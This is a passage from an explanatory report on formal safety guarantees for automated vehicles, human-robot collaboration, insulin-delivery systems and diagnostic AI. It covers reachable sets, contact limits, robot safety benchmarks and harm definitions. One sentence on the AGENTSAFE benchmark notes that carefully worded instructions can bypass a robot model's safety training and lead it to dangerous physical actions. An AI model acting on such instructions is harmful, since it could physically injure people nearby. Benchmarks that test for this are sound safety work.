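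Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That is right about each individual car, because a stationary car does not hit anyone and so meets the specification "do not cause a collision". The specification should also have required the fleet to keep the streets passable, since stopping and requesting help is a good backup when one car cannot handle a situation but a poor one when the same event affects hundreds of cars.

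Waymo decided to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. But the cars stalled again on the Fourth of July 2026, this time without a power cut, and contributed to gridlock during San Francisco's celebrations. The city's mayor then asked California for rules on automated vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

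### Floods and roadworks

Two further recalls in 2026 concerned the edge of the operating domain. According to one NHTSA notice, the software might slow the car on faster roads and then drive it into standing water. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on the software. According to another NHTSA notice, the software might drive the car into a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on that problem.

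Both measures shrink the operating domain until the world model is good enough for what remains. Dalrymple and his co-authors would approve, provided that the car can detect where the domain ends. A company can keep its cars off freeways because their locations are fixed, but a street can flood within minutes. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that a model which predicts traffic well does not necessarily represent the limits within which a safety claim is valid. A car has to detect that visibility or the road surface has changed and determine how the change affects safe driving. To use the RSS formula, for instance, it must convert "the road looks wet" into a value for b.

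On 17 November 2026, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". The company linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). By the next day, Waymo had also paused its whole San Francisco service during a storm. Campbell reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) that several cars could not get through flooded streets and were holding up traffic.

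## Robotics: machines that work beside people

A robot arm in a factory can stop within a fraction of a second, and once stopped it can do little harm. This makes stopping an excellent backup, better than any available to a car in fast traffic. Researchers have used this backup to prove that an arm can work safely next to a moving person, even when a neural network decides where the arm goes. A household robot that takes spoken instructions is a much harder case because it can injure people without touching them.

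### Everywhere a hand could be

People are hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian uncertainty instead, so that the guarantee must hold for everything a person might do.

*Reachability analysis* applies this idea to motion. It computes a *reachable set*, which contains every state a system could be in at a given time, based on where it is now and how fast it can move. If a hand could go left or right, the set includes both.

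Suppose a person's hand can move at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.4 seconds to stop, slowing at a constant rate.

1. In 0.4 seconds the hand can travel 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 metres.
2. The arm travels another 0.2 metres while it brakes.
3. The sensor may misjudge the position of the hand by 0.05 metres.
4. The arm must therefore start braking while the hand is still at least 1.05 metres away.

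If the sensor reading is 0.1 seconds old, the hand may already be 0.2 metres closer, so the required distance between the arm and the hand grows to 1.25 metres. At half the speed, the arm stops in half the time, and the required distance falls to 0.7 metres.

Software usually can't compute a reachable set exactly, so it computes a sound overapproximation, a larger set that is sure to contain the exact one. It encloses each body part and each section of the robot in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can check very quickly whether two capsules overlap.

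### A shield around a neural network

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built these calculations into a *safety shield*, a gatekeeper for a robot's movements. A neural network, which learns by trial and error, proposes a new position for the arm's joints five times a second. The shield runs 250 times a second:

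1. It plans one short step towards the proposed position, followed by a complete stopping manoeuvre.
2. It computes the space the arm will sweep through and the space each body part could reach before the arm has stopped.
3. If the two do not overlap, the arm takes the step. Otherwise it carries out the stopping manoeuvre that the shield approved in the previous round.

The arm starts at rest and never takes a step without an approved way to stop afterwards, so the guarantee has no time limit. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the argument to other kinds of robot.

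Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, with an arm mounted on a desk and the recorded movements of a real person who walks up and uses a wrench. The arm dangerously collided with the person in about 20% of trials without the shield and in none with it. The shield did not reduce how often the arm eventually reached its target, which was about 65% of trials either way. About 25% of the shielded trials ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way. In the remaining 10%, the person walked into the stationary arm, which the specification permits.

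In another experiment, the person always stood on the shortest route to the target. The unshielded network never learned to go around the person, and late in training it still hit them in about a quarter of trials. The shielded network learned to take a longer route.

The proof depends on an assumed maximum hand speed. Thumm and Althoff took 2 m/s from the industrial standard ISO 13855. Two years later, a larger team that included both took 1.6 m/s from the same standard. With a stopping time of 0.4 seconds, the lower figure shortens the safe distance by 16 centimetres. Someone who trips could exceed both speeds, since a freely falling object passes 2 m/s after about 20 centimetres. The hand could then reach the robot arm before it stopped.

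### Turning "do not hurt" into a number

A robot arm that must stop before anyone can touch it will often stop when contact would have been harmless. ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations, therefore covers two methods (ISO, 2025). *Speed and separation monitoring* keeps the moving robot away from people, while *power and force limiting* allows contact but limits its force. According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of the ISO 10218 standards incorporated requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, which were previously in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066.

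The limits concern force, pressure and energy, which are related. An arm with effective mass m and speed v carries energy E = ½mv². If the body part it hits behaves like a spring of stiffness K, the part compresses until it has absorbed that energy, and the force peaks at

F = √(2KE).

For example, if a hand has a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and absorbs 0.49 joules, the force peaks at about 271 newtons, roughly the weight of 28 kilograms. Pressure is this force divided by the contact area. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces.

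It also matters whether the person can move away. A hand in mid-air gives way when the arm pushes it, but a hand against a table does not. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, designed a shield that takes this into account. Their system, SARA shield, uses reachable sets to determine whether the arm could trap a body part against a surface or between two of its own sections. It then slows the arm until its energy is below the limit for that kind of contact. These are some of the limits, in joules:

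| Body part | Blunt surface | Narrow edge, body part free | Narrow edge, body part trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Thumm and colleagues tested an arm with an effective mass of about 4.3 kilograms at one point. A blunt part with that effective mass may touch a hand at 0.48 m/s, but an edge that could trap the hand must stay below 0.10 m/s. The final draft of the ISO standard had a simpler rule, which treated any contact as safe while the robot moved slower than 0.25 m/s. At that speed, the same arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, which is too much for contact with a face. They therefore reject the rule as a guarantee for heavy robots or sharp tools.

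They tested whether the shield keeps the arm within their limits by having the arm press against a force sensor that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They took five measurements for each combination of five body parts and four tool shapes, and none exceeded its limit. The test doesn't show whether the limits prevent injury, which depends on how other researchers measured them.

### Whose body the limits describe

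Most of that research concerns blunt objects and trapped body parts. Volunteers reported when the contact began to hurt. Thumm and colleagues say these studies seem to confirm the ISO limits, although their results vary widely. The evidence is worse for sharp objects. Laboratory tests on skin found the ISO limits too high to prevent damage when a sharp tool traps a body part, so SARA shield uses far lower ones. Its limits for sharp contact assume that human skin is similar to the skin of dewclaws, the small upper claws on some animals' legs.

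The shield also relies on an assumption about body size. It rules out trapping if the gap between the arm and a surface is wider than the body part, using the 95th-percentile width for the population. One person in twenty is larger than that. If such a person's hand fits tightly in a gap that the shield treats as too wide for trapping, the shield may allow an edge to carry 0.375 joules instead of 0.02, almost 19 times too much. Thumm and colleagues assume that somebody will tell the system when an unusually large person is working beside it.

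Children and frail old people may be hurt by contact that a factory worker would hardly notice. The ISO standard excludes them, since it does not cover hazards "when the public or non-working adults have access". It also excludes consumer products, healthcare, service robots, and the hazards of moving an arm around on a mobile platform. Household robot builders can borrow the standard's method, but they have no standard contact limits for young children.

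### The price of caution

Thumm and colleagues measured how much a safety shield slows a robot arm. They recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving in screws, and replayed the recordings next to a simulated arm. They then compared how much of its planned movement the arm completed with and without the shield.

| Method | Movement completed | Proved safe under their assumptions? |
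|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last safe moment before contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Limit energy, assuming every contact could trap someone | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

The robot that stops for anyone nearby and the robot with SARA shield both have a valid proof, but the second does almost fourteen times as much work because it has more detailed information about the person and a more detailed specification. On a real robot arm, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the movement, while the method that stops before contact completed 55.9%.

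If a modeller knew nothing about how people move and assumed a hand could appear anywhere at any moment, the reachable set would fill the room. The shield would then reject every movement, and its proof, though still valid, would show only that the robot is safe when it stands still.

### A robot that takes instructions

Dalrymple and colleagues include a household robot among their examples. It has to clean rooms, tidy up and fetch things. It also has to adapt to each person's needs, move safely around people and ensure that no one is harmed. Its world model covers the layouts of different homes, the tasks and the robot's own limits. The AI is a vision-language model, which processes images and text, and it keeps learning as it works. The paper does not specify a verifier for this example or for the automated car.

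Suppose a woman asks for her heart tablets and the robot brings her husband's sleeping pills. The arm moved slowly and touched nobody, so a shield would have allowed every movement. The harm comes later, from the pills' effect on her, which a contact limit does not cover.

Stopping can also be dangerous. If the robot is frying onions when a child runs into the kitchen, the shield correctly stops the arm, but the pan stays on the heat. The proof for the factory arm assumed that a stopped robot is safe, which isn't true here. Engineers could make the cooker turn off whenever the arm stops, but hot oil can still burn a child who pulls the pan down.

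Engineers can write a rule for each hazard they think of, such as requiring a robot to scan a medicine's barcode and match it to the prescription. These rules are useful, but even together they don't specify that "no harm comes to anyone", which requires a formal definition of harm and a complete list of ways to cause it.

A more cautious world model doesn't solve the problem either. If the model allows for people swallowing anything within reach, the verifier will reject any plan to bring tablets, including the ones the woman needs. To be useful, the robot needs information on which tablets are hers and whether she has taken today's dose.

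### Testing a robot's judgement

For now, developers mostly rely on the AI's own judgement and test how good it is. Google DeepMind's main tests for robots are called ASIMOV, and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the original version. It also presented a way for AI to write a "constitution" for robots, a list of rules in ordinary language drawn from examples of undesirable situations. Such rules are easy to read, but the guarantee depends on how a neural network interprets them, so they rank near the bottom of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of specifications.

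*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presented a harder version, ASIMOV-2.0. The researchers used AI to turn reports of real injuries treated in American hospitals into written scenes and short videos. Five people judged each one, and the researchers discarded any that produced too much disagreement. In one scene, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. The model has to identify the likely injury and its severity, then predict whether telling the grandmother would eliminate, reduce, increase or not affect the risk.

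Another part of the benchmark gives the model a picture and a robot's physical limits, such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The model must point to objects the robot can safely handle.

| Task | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenes | 92.3% correct, averaged over GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge how an action changes the risk | The same scenes | 74% correct for the top models |
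| Judge how severe an injury could be after the action | The same scenes | 66% correct for the top models |
| Find the last moment to intervene, within half a second | 287 videos | 56% correct for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Respect the robot's physical limits | 164 pictures | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were good at recognising danger in a written description but much worse at judging what to do about it. They did worse on videos than on text. Half a second is a generous margin for an intervention, because a hand moving at 2 m/s covers a metre in that time. Robots often need small, fast models, which generally scored lower. Extra reasoning time helped. Jindal and colleagues also trained models on worked examples of reasoning about physical limits, and these beat all the others on that task.

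AI companies have released much stronger models since September 2025, so these scores are out of date. But even a perfect score on the 319 written questions would not rule out an error rate of almost 1%. At that rate, a robot that makes a hundred such judgements a day would average nearly one mistake a day.

Newer tests examine what a robot does as well as what it knows. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of these tests, describes a move from fixed sets of questions to simulations in which the robot's actions have consequences. Some tests are adversarial. AGENTSAFE, for example, shows how carefully worded instructions can bypass a model's safety training and lead it to take dangerous physical actions.

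In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that can control a whole humanoid robot. One model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the task, and another turns its plans into movements. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) also announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether the planning model, in its working role, refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and requests human help when it is uncertain. *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own certification scheme, objects that passing this test does not certify a whole robot or determine what that robot may do at a particular site. The objection is sound, because the same model could control a weak arm in a warehouse or a strong one in a nursery.

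ER 2 can also stop a humanoid when a person comes near and restart it once the area is clear. This resembles the shield, but a neural network decides whether anyone is there. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to stop for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each of them imperfect. As with the sensors of an automated car, this works well only if the layers fail independently. If they all depend on the same camera, a smear on the lens could make them all fail at once. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes such robots as still far from ready for the home.

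### Predicting what happens next

A learned world model could supply some of the missing knowledge by predicting the results of an action. Before a robot can predict how a task will continue, it has to recognise how far the task has got, and even this is difficult. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model sorted video frames into five stages of progress with 57.4% accuracy, better than competing models. Guessing would give 20% if the stages were equally common. The model was better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. At 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late would add 48 millilitres to the cup.

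Errors grow as a model predicts further ahead. Suppose each step of prediction adds an error of at most g, and the motion itself multiplies any existing error by at most L per step. After n steps the total error is at most

g × (1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With g = 1 millimetre, the result depends heavily on L:

- If L = 0.9, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl, the error never exceeds 10 millimetres.
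- If L = 1, the error is at most 50 millimetres after 50 steps.
- If L = 1.1, as when a cup tips over the edge of a table, the bound is 16 millimetres after 10 steps and almost 1.2 metres after 50.

The factory shield avoids most of this growth because it only has to predict until the arm stops. A household task may last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, according to Parada.

The formula gives a sound bound only if g and L hold in every situation the robot may meet. Training does not provide such values, because it only makes the model's average error small on recorded examples, and the error may be much larger in a kitchen unlike any in the recordings.

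*Conformal prediction* gives a weaker, statistical bound. Suppose researchers compare a model's predictions with what happened in 99 cases and sort the errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 12 centimetres, a margin of 12 centimetres will cover the next case with a probability of at least 95%, provided the case comes from the same mix of situations. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses this method in SARA shield, replacing the person's reachable set with a camera-based prediction of their movement plus a conformal margin.

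This can let the arm work closer to people, because most people do not suddenly lunge at it. But the margin is reliable only for people who move like those in the recordings, and someone who slips on a wet floor may not. The original reachable set includes every movement up to the speed limit, whether or not anyone has recorded it.

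## Medicine: automated insulin delivery

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's tissues. People with the condition must take insulin in doses that keep their blood glucose between about 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Below 70, they risk seizures, coma and death. Levels above 180 gradually damage the eyes, kidneys, nerves and heart, and levels that stay above 300 can lead to ketoacidosis, an emergency in which the blood becomes acidic.

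An automated insulin delivery system, or *artificial pancreas*, takes over much of this work. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a control algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. In 2016 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first commercial system, Medtronic's 670G. It adjusts insulin automatically, but the user still has to request extra insulin for meals.

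Automated insulin delivery fits the three-part scheme better than most of medicine does. Physiologists have equations for glucose and insulin that can serve as the world model. The specification can be a range of glucose levels, whereas many other medical aims are hard to measure. The verifier has to check only a few hours ahead, because each dose acts for a limited time.

The task is still difficult. *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Kushner, Bequette and colleagues, 2019) compares it to driving a car with no brakes and an accelerator that sticks. Insulin reaches its peak effect after about 75 minutes and keeps acting for three to five hours. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. It can only stop delivering more until the liver releases glucose.

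Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and a naive controller gives a unit every five minutes while the reading is high. At 200 mg/dL, the person needs two units to get down to 100. The first unit takes about 20 minutes to start working, and by then the controller has given four. Real controllers therefore track the insulin that is still active.

### Equations for a patient

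Richard Bergman and his co-workers proposed the best-known simple world model in 1979. Kushner and her co-authors write this *minimal model* as two equations:

dG/dt = −(S + X) × G

dX/dt = p₂ × I − p₃ × X

- G is the concentration of glucose in the blood.
- S is the rate at which glucose promotes its own removal.
- X is the effect of insulin that has left the blood and reached the fluid between the cells.
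- I is the concentration of insulin in the blood.
- p₂ sets how fast insulin in the blood adds to X, and p₃ how fast X fades.

If S and X are both 0.01 per minute, glucose falls by 2% a minute, which is 4 mg/dL a minute at a level of 200. If insulin then disappears from the blood, X fades gradually, and with p₃ at 0.02 per minute, half the effect remains after 35 minutes. This delay was the most important finding from the model, and it arises because insulin has to leave the blood before it can act.

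These equations have no term that raises glucose. Bergman's group developed the model by injecting glucose straight into the blood of dogs and measuring how it fell. The model therefore leaves out the glucose that the liver makes, as well as digestion, so it cannot represent a meal. It also has no term for exercise, fever or stress, all of which change how strongly insulin acts. The values of S, p₂ and p₃ differ between people and change as a person grows or gains weight.

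Later models added some of this detail. Roman Hovorka's group found that only about 13% of the glucose a fasting person uses depends on insulin, so raising background insulin by 50% during a fast raises total glucose use by only about 7%. After a meal, the same increase raises it by about 50%. A controller tuned for one of these situations could be badly wrong in the other.

### Three hundred virtual patients

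The most influential model is the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua. Its equations, published in 2006, track ten quantities and have nearly 40 parameters for each patient. Researchers estimated how glucose from meals enters the blood by labelling it with tracers and following it through the body. The simulator has 300 virtual subjects (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children) and also simulates errors in the sensor and pump.

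In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing control algorithms, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, a 2026 review. The FDA did not accept it as a substitute for human trials. The simulator can run a day of treatment in under two seconds. *Diabetes Technology*, an earlier review, warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee the same in patients. Simulation is mainly useful for testing extreme situations and rejecting bad algorithms early.

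*Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the approved simulator, the same meal had the same effect at breakfast, lunch and dinner. But real people's response to insulin varies over the day, and their glucose often rises around dawn. Visentin and colleagues introduced a version that added both effects, and its daily glucose curves closely matched sensor data from real patients.

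A model is easier to fit to a population than to one person. Kushner and her co-authors note that 27 of the model's parameters are free, that some vary over time, and that measuring others requires radioactive tracers. Many sets of values could fit the glucose and insulin records a doctor has. An algorithm that is safe for all 300 virtual subjects may still be unsafe for a real patient, because nobody has shown that those subjects cover everyone.

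### A target is not a safety rule

An international consensus in 2019 set targets for most people with diabetes, summarised in *Time in range*. Let G(t) be a person's glucose at time t, let T be the length of the period, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Two of the targets are:

(1/T) ∫ 1[70 ≤ G(t) ≤ 180] dt > 0.70

(1/T) ∫ 1[G(t) < 54] dt < 0.01

Glucose should be between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 70% of the time and below 54 for less than 1%. The consensus also limits time below 70 to 4%. Frail patients have a stricter limit on time below 70 and need to be in range only half the time. In pregnancy, the range is 63 to 140.

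These formulas are precise, but they are averages. Doctors usually assess them over 14 days, and 1% of 14 days is 3 hours and 22 minutes. A person could spend three hours of a single night below 54, which might be fatal, and still meet the target. A safety rule has to apply at every moment, for example

G(t) ≥ 70 for all t.

A rule against causing low blood sugar is also a poor specification by itself, because a pump that never delivers insulin satisfies it, but the pump's user will develop ketoacidosis.

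The two aims can conflict when control is imperfect. Suppose a system can keep glucose within 60 mg/dL of its target. The target must be at least 130 to rule out anything below 70, but glucose may then reach 190. A target of 120 keeps glucose from exceeding 180 but may let it fall to 60. The permitted range is 110 mg/dL wide and glucose may vary across 120, so no target satisfies both limits, and someone has to decide which matters more.

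*Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* covers 8,604 people with a hybrid system that lets users choose their glucose target. About 34% of the children aged 2 to 6 used a target of 140 to 159 mg/dL at some point, compared with 11% of adults aged 23 to 65. Parents may reasonably accept higher glucose in return for fewer lows in a child too young to describe the symptoms.

### Searching for a bad night

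Sriram Sankaranarayanan of the University of Colorado and his collaborators have searched for failures in insulin controllers and tried to prove that none exist. Much of this work concerns an algorithm published by Garry Steil and colleagues, which is the basis of the Medtronic system. The algorithm calculates a dose from how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing, then subtracts an allowance for insulin still active.

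Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues, in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas*, connected a controller of this kind to the equations behind the UVA/Padova simulator. A program then looked for the worst possible night by varying about 130 inputs, including the size of dinner, a late snack, the timing of mealtime insulin and sensor errors of up to 20 mg/dL. It checked six requirements over roughly ten hours of a twelve-hour night:

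| Requirement | Worst case found |
|---|---|
| Glucose never falls below 70 | About 75 |
| Glucose never exceeds 350 | 472 |
| The controller gives no insulin when glucose is 90 or less | Violated |
| Glucose is at most 200 around waking | 180 |
| Glucose never stays above 240 for three hours | Violated |
| Glucose never stays at 70 or less for two and a half hours | At most 85 for that long |

The program found each violation within about 90 seconds. The high readings are weaker evidence against the controller than they seem, because the scenarios allowed the user to eat 150 grams of carbohydrate without taking any insulin for it. Giving insulin when glucose is 90 or below is more clearly a controller error, although sensor error may contribute.

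For the other three requirements, the program searched for almost an hour each without finding a violation, which is encouraging but not a proof.

A later study, *Model-based falsification of an artificial pancreas control system*, tested the unmodified software of an overnight controller already in clinical trials. It found patterns of sensor error that made the software's forecasts wrong, so that the pump failed to stop or restart when it should. It found no case in which the software ordered excess insulin while glucose was low.

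### Proving a night safe

*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) goes further and covers every case in its model. The controller is deliberately simple and switches between five preset insulin rates as the sensor reading crosses certain levels. The modelled night lasts 12 hours and begins with a meal of 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate and a glucose level between 120 and 160 mg/dL. Every sensor reading may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction.

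The verifier computes a reachable set, as the safety shield for a robot arm does. For each five-minute step of the night, it takes all the glucose levels possible at the start, works out which insulin rates the controller might choose, and calculates the glucose levels that could result. After 144 steps it has bounds for the whole night. The full calculation takes less than six minutes.

With the first set of insulin rates, glucose could never fall below 70, but the verifier could not rule out levels above 300. Glucose never reached 300 in simulations, so this may have been a false alarm caused by the verifier's conservative estimates. With a second, higher set of rates, glucose stayed between 70 and 300 in every case. Neither set met the third requirement, that glucose be between 70 and 180 in the last two hours before waking.

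This is an impressive proof about a nonlinear model of a human body, but it covers only one set of patient parameters, one meal and no exercise. Chen and colleagues also replaced the equations for digestion with simpler ones that matched them closely, without proving a bound on the difference. They reasoned that the original equations were only fitted to error-prone measurements. That is sensible, but it means the model is not a sound overapproximation of the patient.

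### Models from patients' own records

Kushner, Bortz and colleagues (2018), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Artificial Pancreas Verification and Synthesis*, dealt with differences between people by fitting separate models to each patient. They had overnight records from 50 people, with 40 nights for each. Their models predict a range of future glucose levels instead of a single value. For one patient, the prediction for half an hour ahead was

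0.81 × (glucose now) + 0.29 × (glucose 30 minutes ago) − 10.98 × (active insulin 30 minutes ago),

plus an error between −41.5 and 39.9. If glucose is now 150 and was 140 half an hour ago, with one unit of insulin active then, the prediction is 151, and the range runs from about 110 to 191. Other models predict the same moment from different parts of the record, and the true value should lie where all their ranges overlap.

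The researchers combined these models with Steil's algorithm and calculated the highest and lowest glucose possible over five hours. With the usual rule for tuning the controller to a patient's daily insulin needs, they could rule out high glucose for 38 of the 44 patients they analysed, but low glucose for only 2. A new rule, which also uses a blood test of long-term glucose control, kept 82% within bounds. Most of those patients had supplied the data for the rule, so it might work less well for new ones.

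The 42 patients with a possible low would not necessarily have had one, because the analysis considers the worst case. Kushner and colleagues point out that commercial systems add safety features to the published equations, such as stopping the pump when they predict a low. Clinical experience with these systems suggests that the analysis is too pessimistic about them.

The analysis is too optimistic in other respects. On average, 95% of the readings that the researchers had held back fell within the predicted range. Five hours contain 60 five-minute steps, so if misses were independent, the chance of no misses in all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Misses probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but a patient whom the analysis clears could still have a low. The data also contain no meals or exercise, and the researchers had to leave out nights when a patient needed emergency carbohydrates,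 which were the nights with the most dangerous lows.

In *Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties*, Paoletti, Liu and colleagues (2017) used past records to define sets of plausible eating and exercise patterns, then designed a controller for the worst case within those sets. The sets represent Knightian uncertainty about the patient's behaviour. The controller kept virtual patients' blood glucose in range about 93% of the time, but an unusually large meal may fall outside the sets.

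### Virtual patients and real ones

Real patients usually spend less time in the safe glucose range than simulated ones. In *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou and Ren (2022) simulated two control algorithms, which kept glucose in the safe range 93% and 79% of the time. The figure was 66% in the clinical trial they used for comparison. Better algorithms may explain part of the difference, but real patients also make mistakes that simulated patients don't, such as forgetting to charge their pumps.

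*Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring* gives an idea of how demanding the consensus targets are. Two years after children with type 1 diabetes received continuous sensors, 26% met the target of spending more than 70% of the time in range, and 46% met the target of spending less than 1% of the time below 54 mg/dL. The study was about sensors, so it does not measure what automated delivery can achieve.

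Average results are little help in judging the risk of rare disasters. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation*, observed that nobody knew how safe any of these systems was, because the worst outcomes are so uncommon. They proposed simulations that concentrate on dangerous cases, which can estimate a small risk much faster than ordinary simulation. The estimate still depends on the virtual patient being accurate.

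### When the sensor reads low

All these analyses assume that the sensor is roughly accurate. In November 2025 Abbott warned customers that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors were giving falsely low glucose readings. About 3 million sensors were affected, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*.

Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by 7 January 2026, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The first alert, reproduced in the Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT*, listed 736 injuries and seven deaths as of 14 November. None of the deaths was in the United States. In February the FDA put the recall in its most serious class.

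The FDA describes harm from people's own decisions. Someone who sees a falsely low glucose reading may eat carbohydrates they don't need, or skip or delay insulin. The notice does not attribute the injuries to automated pumps, but a control algorithm given the same reading would also wrongly reduce or withhold insulin.

With the second set of rates, the controller that Chen and colleagues verified should run the pump at 1.2 when a patient's true glucose is 250 mg/dL. If the sensor reads 100, the pump runs at 0.3, and glucose may keep rising. The proof allowed for sensor errors of 10 mg/dL, and this error is 150. Chen and colleagues had said that no algorithm can be expected to cope with large errors, because it generally cannot tell a false reading from a true one.

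The rule against low blood glucose would probably still hold, because the patient is getting less insulin. The time-in-range target would not reveal the fault either if the same sensor measures it. A true level of 250 mg/dL that reads as 150 counts as time in range, so the fault can make a patient's control look better than it is. A runtime monitor needs evidence independent of that sensor to detect this. The FDA advises patients to check with a blood glucose meter when a reading does not match their symptoms.

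### When stopping is the danger

Stopping the pump is the natural backup for an insulin system, since too much insulin can kill within hours, but it is safe only for a while. In November 2026 the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps whose monitor for blocked tubing was raising false alarms. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that the pump suspends insulin after such an alarm until the user acknowledges it and restarts delivery. A user who sleeps through a false alarm gets no insulin until morning. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths.

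## Medicine: diagnosis and treatment advice

A system that diagnoses illness and recommends treatment has a much broader task than an insulin pump, which controls one quantity for a few hours at a time. The system may face any disease, and its advice can affect a patient for years. Dalrymple and colleagues include such a system among their examples. Its specification requires precise diagnosis from the patient's symptoms, insight into the causes, and "precise and effective" treatment recommendations. Its world model is a "model of the human body", plus a model of outside factors that contribute to disease. They do not name a verifier for this example.

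Neither part can be checked as written. Suppose 2 in 100 patients with a certain kind of headache are bleeding into the brain and the rest have migraine. A system that always diagnoses migraine is right 98% of the time and misses every bleed. A checkable specification must therefore state which mistakes matter most, how sure the system must be before it rules out a dangerous disease, and when it should order another test instead of answering. To define "effective", it must also state which outcome to measure, when to measure it, and which other treatment to compare against.

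The world model would have to give, for every disease, the probability of each combination of symptoms and test results. It would also need to predict how each disease develops under each treatment, how treatments interact, and how all of this varies between patients, including those who don't take their medication.

A more modest specification is that the advice must not harm the patient. This requires a formal definition of harm, which Dalrymple and his co-authors offer in an appendix.

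### A formal definition of harm

The definition comes from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). Halpern also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. The definition starts from a *causal model*, a set of equations that calculate each variable from the variables that influence it. To find what would have happened under another treatment, the modeller changes the treatment variable and recalculates everything that depends on it. Each outcome has a utility from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The modeller also chooses a *default utility*, d, the utility the person could normally expect.

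An act harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome has a utility below d.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Suppose a treatment leaves a patient at 0.6, and another treatment would have left them at 0.9. The second condition holds, so whether the treatment did harm depends on the default, d. It did no harm if the default is no treatment, which would have left the patient at 0.5, but it did harm if the default is standard care, which would have left them at 0.7.

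The same authors measure the amount of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022). If u is the utility of the actual outcome and u′ that of the best alternative, then

harm = min(d, u′) − u, or 0 if this is negative.

The harm is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 when d is 0.7, and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 when d is 1 (full health).

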